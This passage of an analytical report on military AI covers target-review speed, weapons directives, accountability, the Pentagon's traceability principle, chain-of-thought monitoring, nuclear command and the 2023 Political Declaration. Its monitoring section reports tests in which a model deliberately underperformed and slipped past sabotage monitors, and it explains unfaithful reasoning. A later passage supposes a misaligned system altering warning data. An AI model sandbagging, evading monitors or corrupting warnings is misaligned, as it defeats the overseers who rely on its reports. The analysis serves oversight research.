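| 37,000 | 19 seconds |

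(The staffing is invented, so the last row's closeness to the 20 seconds in Abraham's report is a coincidence.)

Reviewing each of the 37,000 for half an hour would take 18,500 hours. The 20 reviewers would need about three months, while finishing in one day would take 1,850 reviewers. An army can therefore review targets carefully if it takes more time or assigns more staff, but target-generating software is supposed to reduce the need for both.

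At the Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, the 20 people in the cell would each have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing but decide. A single commander making every decision would have 3.6 seconds. Some decisions would be easy, such as dismissing an obvious decoy, and a larger force would have more people to share them. But one person probably could not weigh the likely civilian deaths from a strike in 3.6 seconds.

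A strike rate is weak evidence of the quality of review unless one also knows how many people reviewed the targets, when they started and what evidence they had. The 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours in Iran averaged one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel. With 20 of them on duty around the clock, each target would get almost half an hour of review, and more if the review had begun before the war.

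More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for errors. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often won't look for errors if the system is usually right.

### Why weapons rules may not apply

Maven is not an autonomous weapon under DoD Directive 3000.09, because it helps select targets but does not engage them. A person approves the strike, and the weapon may be an ordinary guided missile that would need no senior review under the directive. An American version of Lavender would not count as an autonomous weapon either, even if an officer spent only 20 seconds approving each name. The Congressional Research Service could therefore find no public evidence that Claude was used in an autonomous weapon, even though Claude was helping to plan strikes at the time.

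Probasco calls Maven a decision-support system and lists the directive first among the policies that guide the Pentagon's responsible use of AI. The directive is therefore relevant to Maven as guidance, but this does not mean that three senior officials must approve Maven as they would a new autonomous weapon.

The distinction is defensible. A person can reject a target that a system recommends, but not one that a munition is already choosing for itself. A broad definition could also include maps and intelligence databases that armies have used for decades. Formal reviews before development and again before fielding would suit Maven badly, because the corps revised the software in 90-day cycles and sometimes replaced the companies that supplied its algorithms.

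The distinction works less well when approval becomes automatic. Software that picks a man, an officer who checks only his sex and a pilot who bombs his house can together produce much the same result as an autonomous weapon, although none of them alone meets the definition of one. CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system would address this. The draft that diplomats discussed in Geneva required a person to verify AI-identified targets. It might also have helped, but only if it had defined verification, because otherwise confirming that a target is male could count.

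The law of war still applies to strikes planned with decision-support systems, and the IDF says it follows that law. But the systems may not have to go through the testing and approval that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons. If a recommendation system makes a kind of error that its reviewers can't see, those steps are the most likely to reveal it.

### The moral crumple zone and legal accountability

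The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person protects the technology and the reputations of those who built and bought it.

An officer in B.'s position would fit the description well. Suppose he approves a strike on a man who turns out to be a militant's brother, carrying the militant's old phone. His approval is on record, but other people chose the training data, accepted a 10 percent error rate and reduced his job to checking the target's sex. Punishing only him would not stop the next officer from making the same mistake.

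Operators sometimes have more control. Another of Abraham's sources said that one day, on his own initiative, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later called it a serious decision. Because he had control over it, it would be fair to hold him accountable for it.

Defenders of human approval reply that a named decision-maker preserves legal accountability, because a court can't try a database. If a person must approve each strike, investigators know whom to question first, and a government can't simply blame the software. The approver may also refuse or demand better evidence, and can testify about orders from superiors. These are good reasons to require a named approver, even for someone who fears that the approver will become a scapegoat.

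Nobody may be legally at fault, however. As the IDF points out, a commander's assessment is legally judged by the information available before the strike, not by the results. A commander who reasonably relied on a wrong list may have broken no law. Accountability would be more useful if someone also had to sign for the earlier decisions to set the threshold, accept the error rate and stop examining the raw intelligence.

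None of this prevents errors by itself. If two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and their reviewers make the same brief check and catch none of the errors, both will attack 100 wrong targets, even if only one records who approved each strike. The records will help investigators afterwards, and fear of an investigation might make some reviewers more careful, though the experiment with pilots gives little reason to count on that. Conversely, a software rule that blocked any strike until a second, independent source confirmed the target's identity could prevent many errors without making it any clearer who was to blame for the rest.

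## The Pentagon's traceability principle and opaque recommendations

According to Abraham's sources, an officer reviewing Lavender's selections could see a name and approve it within seconds. If the screen had also shown that the score depended mostly on one phone, the officer might have asked who was carrying it. As worded, the Pentagon's ethical principle of traceability requires less than this kind of information, and nobody can yet reliably supply such reasons for a language model's recommendations.

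### Five principles for military AI

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They apply outside combat as well as in it, so they cover Maven and an office chatbot, which DoD Directive 3000.09 does not. Lopez, in *Pentagon Adopts Five Principles Of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, gives all five:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
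- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people understand the technology, and its methods, data and design are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department can detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system that misbehaves.

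The full text of the traceability principle, in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". It does not specify how much understanding is appropriate or which personnel are relevant, and it does not require anyone to know why a system made a particular recommendation.

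### From the 2019 proposal to the 2026 strategy

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the defense secretary, proposed the principles in October 2019. Its *AI Principles* called for the Pentagon's "AI engineering discipline" to be advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand its systems. The Pentagon changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" and applied the requirement to the development and deployment of its AI capabilities. The new wording could be stricter, since a commander or an analyst may count as relevant, or looser, since officials decide who is relevant. In a passage warning against expecting AI to think like a person, the board acknowledged that "we have no full comprehension of how a machine mind functions".

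Officials then spent several years trying to turn the principles into procedures. A 2021 memorandum set six "tenets", which included governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, and a trained workforce. In June 2022 Hicks, the deputy secretary who later approved the revised weapons directive, signed a 47-page implementation pathway that divided the work into 64 lines of effort. She said the pathway made the policy "tractable for implementation", according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'*. In November 2023 the Department of Defense published a Responsible AI Toolkit to help project teams find and reduce risks at each stage of development. The department's *Responsible AI* page went further than the principles, stating that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with them.

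Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council where officials were supposed to solve shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In the GAO's survey of ten projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. In an NPR story carried by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction".

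Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 changed the policy without mentioning the five principles. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, directs officials to avoid models with ideological "tuning", to use models free from company restrictions on lawful military use, and to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Since the ethical principles came from a memorandum rather than a statute, the board could presumably waive requirements that rest on them. Hegseth also asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining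 alignment.

Hegseth was blunter in a speech three days later, saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI," according to Techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026). That amounts to disowning one of the five principles, at least as a slogan.

The principles nevertheless appear to remain in force. The strategy does not rescind them, and in October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still described Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that Marine Corps guidance on the new terminology says responsible-use rules do not change. Project managers can still cite the traceability principle, but they probably have less to fear than before if they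 ignore it.

### Records, general understanding and reasons

People use "traceability" for at least three kinds of knowledge. An auditor may want records of which model a team used, what data it learned from and who changed it. An operator may need a general understanding of how the system works and where it tends to fail. A commander deciding on a strike may want to know why the system recommended a particular target. A project can do well on one of these and badly on another.

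In recent Pentagon rules, traceability mainly means keeping records. An instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that others can assess the risk and trace the AI-driven parts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. These records would help an investigator find every program a faulty model had been used on, but not determine why the model wrote a faulty line.

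Suppose an Army unit uses an image classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories, to find howitzers in satellite photographs. The Army commissioned the classifier and owns the 60,000 labelled pictures used to train it, so keeping good records mostly takes discipline. A general understanding is also possible. The engineers know that the classifier turns a picture into a score between 0 and 1, and they can measure how often it is wrong in desert, forest and snow. They probably can't say what each of its millions of weights contributes, but an analyst can learn that the classifier is unreliable in snow without knowing that.

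The engineers can also learn something about why the classifier flagged a particular picture by covering one part of it at a time and running the classifier again. If covering the barrel lowers the score from 0.94 to only 0.91, but covering the tyre tracks lowers it to 0.30, the classifier was relying mainly on the tracks. An analyst who knows this will look for a barrel before approving anything. The method is imperfect because the classifier saw no pictures with grey squares over them in training, so the square itself may change the score.

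A language model is harder to trace in every respect. Suppose a military staff gives a model 200 intelligence reports and asks which of six bridges to strike, and it recommends the northern one. The staff can log the model's version, the reports and the answer. But a company trained the model, and the Pentagon may know little about the training data. Contract guidance issued in October 2026 allows officials to ask vendors about training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The guidance is meant to enforce rules against ideological bias, though the same documents might help with other problems. It states that the information available will depend on the contractor's relationship with the model's developer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which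 cites DefenseScoop's reporting. A firm that resells another company's model, for example, may not have the developer's records.

The staff can learn how language models in general are trained and that such models sometimes invent facts. This is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model compares bridges, a task its developer may never have tested.

To find out why the model chose the northern bridge, the staff could remove one report at a time and ask again, much as the engineers covered parts of the photograph. This would take 200 runs. But if two reports contained the same decisive fact, removing only one would not change the answer, and the staff might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair would take another 19,900 runs. The model may also give different answers to the same question, so the staff would need to repeat each run. A busy staff officer is much more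 likely to ask the model for its reasons, or to read the reasoning it wrote before answering.

### Explanations and the acceptance of wrong advice

Reasons can help a reviewer reject a bad recommendation, but they can also make it more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied which effect was stronger. In user studies with three datasets, people made decisions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. For some participants, the system also explained its recommendations.

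The equal accuracy matters because it means people can't improve their results simply by deferring to the machine more often. If a person is right 70 percent of the time and a machine 90 percent, anything that makes the person accept more of the machine's advice will tend to improve the results, even an explanation with no useful content. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved results, but only where the machine working alone beat both the person and the best human-machine team, so people could have gained just by deferring. When the two are equally accurate, an explanation has to help people tell good advice from bad.

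It did not do so in these experiments. People and the AI system did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 recommendations, explanations of this kind would lower the share of errors a reviewer catches from 90 percent towards 40 percent.

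The participants were not reviewing targets, and AI systems in 2020 explained themselves less fluently than language models do now. More fluent explanations seem unlikely to solve the problem, since a well-written reason for a wrong answer can still persuade a reviewer to accept it. An explanation probably helps more when it gives the reviewer something to check. An officer who reads "The score depends on this phone, last confirmed as his eight months ago" would know to ask whether the man still has the phone, while "This man resembles known militants" gives the officer nothing to check. B. said that many of Lavender's errors came from phones that had changed hands. If so, the more specific reason might have saved some of the people wrongly marked, provided that the officer had time to pursue it and permission to reject the target.

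### What a chain of thought leaves out

Many language models write a chain of thought before answering, but their training does not guarantee that this text includes everything that influenced the answer. The model generates both the same way, one piece after another. The chain of thought may still look like the explanation a commander wants, because it can refer to particular reports, weigh alternatives and mention doubts.

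Researchers can test for omissions without understanding a model's internal workings. They could ask the question about the bridges twice, adding a line to the second file that says the colonel prefers the northern one. If, over many repetitions, the model recommends the southern bridge without that line and the northern bridge with it, but its chain of thought discusses only traffic and air defenses, then the chain of thought has left out what changed the answer. AI researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. An officer who read it would see a sensible military argument and would not know that the colonel's preference had changed the recommendation.

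AI companies also use the chain of thought to catch models misbehaving. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the text and alerts a person if it finds signs of, say, a plan to get around a security rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

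OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, gave some support to that warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has lower "monitorability" than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's longer technical document, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the fall "substantial" in the same document, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

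OpenAI measured this under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, where it pushed the model to evade the monitors. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Under adversarial conditions, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. From this, OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model would have to write down more of its work on a hard problem.

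These results do not show that Astra misbehaves more often. OpenAI says they come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

That is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. If an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 percent, there are 80 flags. A newer model with 40 flags may have misbehaved 50 times if the monitor is as good as before, or 80 times if it now catches only half. To tell which, OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, such as a record of the files it changed. The company accepts the general point and says the results underline the need for ways to audit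 alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before writing anything. Several AI-safety experts worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

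OpenAI's tests looked for evidence of misbehaviour, not for why a model preferred one bridge. The results still matter to the Pentagon because they show that a new model's chain of thought can be less informative than its predecessor's. Hegseth's strategy directs the AI office to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. Officers who spent a year learning how far to trust one model's written reasoning might have to start again with its successor.

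### When test results can replace an explanation

People rely on many things they can't explain. Soldiers trust dogs to find explosives without knowing which chemicals the dogs smell, and doctors used anaesthetics long before anyone had a good account of how they work. Trials and experience showed when each could be trusted. On this view, a commander needs to know how often a system is right in conditions like the present ones, and demanding an explanation only adds information that may be misleading.

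The Pentagon's "reliable" principle supports this position, since it calls for well-defined uses and testing within them but doesn't mention explanations. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times that people can exercise proper judgment over military AI only if they know its "operating boundaries", which they learn by developing, testing and training with it. An operator can know those boundaries without knowing the reason for any single output. The Bansal experiments also favour this view, since they give little reason to think an explanation would have improved the operator's decisions.

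The howitzer classifier is a good candidate for trust based on testing. Its task is narrow, its answers are right or wrong, and engineers can test it on thousands of pictures. But the test results have to reflect the conditions of use. Suppose the classifier is right on 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures, or 98 percent. If 9,500 of the pictures show desert and 500 show snow, it could be right on 99 percent of the desert pictures and only 79 percent of the snowy ones. An analyst in a winter campaign who knew only the overall figure would expect one error in 50 and get about one in five. Breaking down the results by terrain would help this analyst more than an explanation of each classification.

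Even a perfect test record may provide limited assurance about an AI agent. If an agent makes no serious error in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. At that error rate, an agent issuing 4,000 commands a day would make about 12 serious errors daily. The trials must also use the version of the model that will be deployed. If a new version arrives every few months and the forces have 30 days to deploy it, testers will often have to choose between testing briefly and delivering late.

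Some recommendations are very hard to test. A language model might advise a commander that destroying a bridge will not draw a neighbouring country into the war. Few past cases closely resemble this one, experts disagree about many of them, and nobody will learn what would have happened if the commander had rejected the advice. Test results therefore can't replace an explanation, but the model's chain of thought is also a poor substitute for test results because it may leave out what drove the answer.

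Astra could deliberately do badly on a test when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, which a howitzer classifier can't do. For models with that ability, evaluators need other evidence to support a test score, such as how the model behaves in ordinary use and how it works internally.

The staff choosing a bridge can still use the model if they treat its recommendation as a suggestion of where to look, read the most important reports themselves, and have an analyst who has not seen the recommendation compare the bridges. This takes longer, and a staff that bought the model to save time may not want to do it. But the commander would then be relying on evidence about the bridges, which the staff can check, instead of on the model's account of its own reasoning.

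## Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

A president who learns that nuclear missiles are on the way can't take a day to check doubtful advice from a language model, as a staff usually can when the advice is about a bridge. A long-range missile flies between Russia and the United States in about half an hour. Officers need part of that time to detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, who may have ten minutes or less to choose a response. Several governments have promised that a person will always make this choice, but they have promised less about the warnings and advice that come before it, where AI is likely to do a growing share of the work.

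### What governments have promised

In the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment from the launch order to the warnings and intelligence behind it. The department did not list the actions it considered critical.

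Britain and France joined the United States in making a nearly identical promise in a working paper for the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An early draft of the 2023 Political Declaration, an American-led statement on military AI, used the same language. Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is looser, promising "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems. Under this wording, ministers keep the decision, but software may do much of the work that informs them.

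Congress has concentrated on the launch order. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several House members proposed a ban on federal spending for any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but their bill did not become law. The defense authorization act of December 2024 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The statement also protects the validation of messages from commanders, but it does not mention warning or intelligence and sets no penalty. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility in military AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

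The best-known promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions came from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who affirmed in Peru in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to a commentary in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2025). American participants in talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had treated their concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

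The published sentence of the 2024 accord is narrower than the newspaper's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Either country could let AI sort radar signals, summarize intelligence and draft strike options without breaking the promise, as long as a person makes the final decision.

### Where AI can enter before the launch order

In a launch under attack, satellites first detect the heat of rocket engines. Radars then track the missiles, and officers at a warning center judge whether the signals are genuine. Commanders brief the president, who chooses among plans the military prepared long before. Other officers check that the order is authentic, and crews carry it out.

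AI could help at each of these steps without launching anything. A program might classify the heat signature, estimate where the missiles will land, search recent intelligence for signs of preparation and rank the president's options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI should improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The distinction is sensible, but a president with four minutes left may have little to base a decision on except the program's ranking.

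The Soviet Union built an extreme version of this arrangement in the 1980s. Once leaders had activated the secret Perimeter system in a crisis, it would monitor for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, authority to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. This kept humans in the loop, but they would have almost no information beyond the machine's report. Perimeter was also meant to reduce the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, since leaders could wait if they knew that retaliation would follow their deaths.

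### Petrov's doubt

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker outside Moscow, could not launch anything himself. He had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket engines.

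Petrov later explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of the Washington Post. He expected an American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, since an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in return. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radars had not confirmed its alert. Still, he put the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent.

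Petrov doubted the warning because of his expectations about how a nuclear war would start, which did not come from the satellite data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable reason to question its radar, because a lone anti-radiation missile was a plausible threat. Petrov's expectations could also have been wrong. Soviet leaders feared a small, sudden strike meant to kill them, and an officer with that scenario in mind might have believed the report of five missiles. It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often claim, because his superiors might also have noticed that the radars had detected no missiles and waited.

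Petrov worked in early warning, several steps away from the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Biden–Xi promise would allow either country to replace an officer in his position with software. The 2022 American wording probably would not, because few actions are more critical to informing a president than judging whether an attack is real.

### If AI had also filtered the radar data

The radars were useful to Petrov because they were separate from the satellites. A modern warning center might use a program that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. Distant radars can't detect missiles until they rise above the horizon, several minutes after launch, so engineers could reasonably train the program to give little weight to an empty radar screen early in an attack. The officer might then see "attack likely" and never learn that the radars had found nothing.

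Filtering can also make intelligence reports seem to confirm an alarm. If a language model searches thousands of reports for signs of an attack after a satellite alarm, it will probably find some troop movements or a cancelled holiday for submarine crews, but it could find such things in most weeks.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether warning sources are independent. Suppose that on a tense night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000, and that the satellites always detect a real attack but give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 percent, because false alarms are a hundred times as common as attacks. If equally accurate radars independently confirm the alarm, the chance rises to about 91 percent. But suppose that one program filters both sets of data, and that in half the cases where it mistakes sunlight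 for missiles, it also turns stray radar echoes into matching tracks. The chance of a real attack, given both signals, is then about 2 percent. An officer who thinks the sources are independent would still put it at about 91 percent.

AI might also have prevented the 1983 alarm, for instance by comparing the flashes with the position of the sun and the clouds. Banning it from warning systems would give up that benefit. A better requirement would be to give the officer at least one source that the AI has not processed, and to make the display show when sources disagree.

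### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to study what advice language models might give in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models escalated at first, none reduced tensions over the course of a game, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through post-training, so people would be unlikely to choose it as an adviser.

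For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions, and the differences depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the discussion. When the models simulated debates, the players hardly disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that tested a plan with such a simulation would be unlikely to encounter independent judgment like Petrov's.

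Tests of newer models have not been reassuring. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for a battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. This is worrying if a model is advising a president who has ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

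These studies differ too much in design to show that newer models are more warlike than those of 2024. Payne started with two nuclear powers already in a crisis, while Rivera and colleagues also used a scenario in which nothing had yet happened, and the games offered different choices. Small changes in instructions matter too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* repeated an earlier war game with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make, and escalation fell substantially. It concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. It also cites a comparison in which one small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a ministry's choice of supplier could affect the advice it gets.

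*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends this kind of testing to scenarios about proliferation and arms control. This is useful because officials will ask for advice on treaties far more often than on launches.

Simulated games can't show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. They have no real consequences for the model or for human players, so the experts' choices are an imperfect standard too. A model may also treat the exercise as a story or a puzzle, and it has learned about nuclear crises from strategy books, histories and novels because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. In most of these games the models made the decisions themselves, but under every promise described here a model could at most advise. To learn whether its advice is dangerous, researchers would have to measure how often officers under time pressure followed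 its bad recommendations.

### The UN votes and the talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2025, the UN General Assembly took up AI in nuclear command for the first time. Mexico proposed the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". This goes further than the Biden–Xi promise because it covers these systems as well as the launch decision. On December 1, 118 countries voted in favour and nine against, with 44 abstaining.

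All the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. The United States, Russia and France were among those voting against, and China abstained. The United States and France had promised much the same thing in 2022, so they were presumably objecting more to a UN demand about their command systems than to human control itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to a general dislike of international rules on AI. The American delegation had said that a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime".

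That companion resolution passed by 167 votes to five and led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices. The October 2026 committee vote for treaty negotiations was about autonomous weapons, not nuclear command.

Trump and Xi, meanwhile, agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, which *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (TAG24) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed. After they met again at the White House in September, the American account promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), with its next exchange by November. The Chinese account added that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks points out that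 these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments were still setting up the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A call between the two governments might help an officer in Petrov's position,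 though a denial from the suspected attacker is weak evidence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

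Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a much weaker word than "control" and applies even to the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

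Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen to declare that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would force countries to comply.

### What the promise is worth

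A promise to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons is unusually clear because a launch is a rare and unmistakable act. It also requires little change, since people already make the decision and no government has to give up a weapon or buy new equipment. Rivals can make it even when they agree on little else. China accepted it within months of dismissing American worries about runaway AI, and while rejecting talks on the size of its arsenal. An American or Chinese official who wants to automate retaliation now has to argue for breaking a promise made by the head of state.

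In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated response system, because faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to act. Their concern about time is reasonable, but an automated response would make a false alarm far more dangerous. A country can protect its ability to retaliate in other ways, such as by keeping missiles on submarines that survive a first strike. A president who knows those submarines are safe can wait to see whether an attack is real.

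Verification is a more serious weakness. Inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms, as the Ta Nea commentary observes, and no nuclear power would let a rival examine the software that handles its launch orders. Even if an inspection succeeded, the next software update could make it outdated. Countries do have their own incentive to keep this promise, because leaders rarely want to hand over their most important power. That incentive is much weaker for warning and intelligence, where automation could provide a faster and possibly more accurate picture.

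The promise to keep humans in control clearly protects against a malfunctioning program that would otherwise launch by itself. It protects much less against misplaced trust, because a leader who believes a false warning can order a launch while humans remain in full control. A misaligned or hostile system might not need launch authority either if it could alter the warning data or forge an order. Of the texts on human control described here, only the American law of 2024 expressly mentions validating messages from commanders, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide how to protect that process.

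## The 2023 Political Declaration's deactivation commitment and the shutdown problem

In February 2023, the first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy repeated the 2022 American promise to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions. The Declaration is a set of guidelines that the United States wrote for its own armed forces and invited other countries to endorse. By November it no longer included the nuclear promise, but it kept a weaker form of a second commitment, that armed forces should be able to switch off AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Switching a system off is an obvious remedy for loss of control and suits most of the machines that armed forces use today, but AI-safety researchers have spent more than a decade studying why it might fail on more capable ones.

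### Two versions of the Declaration

The State Department released the first version of the declaration on February 16, 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* contains its twelve statements. The final version, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures and omits both the phrase on human judgment and the nuclear clause.

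| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | No clause |
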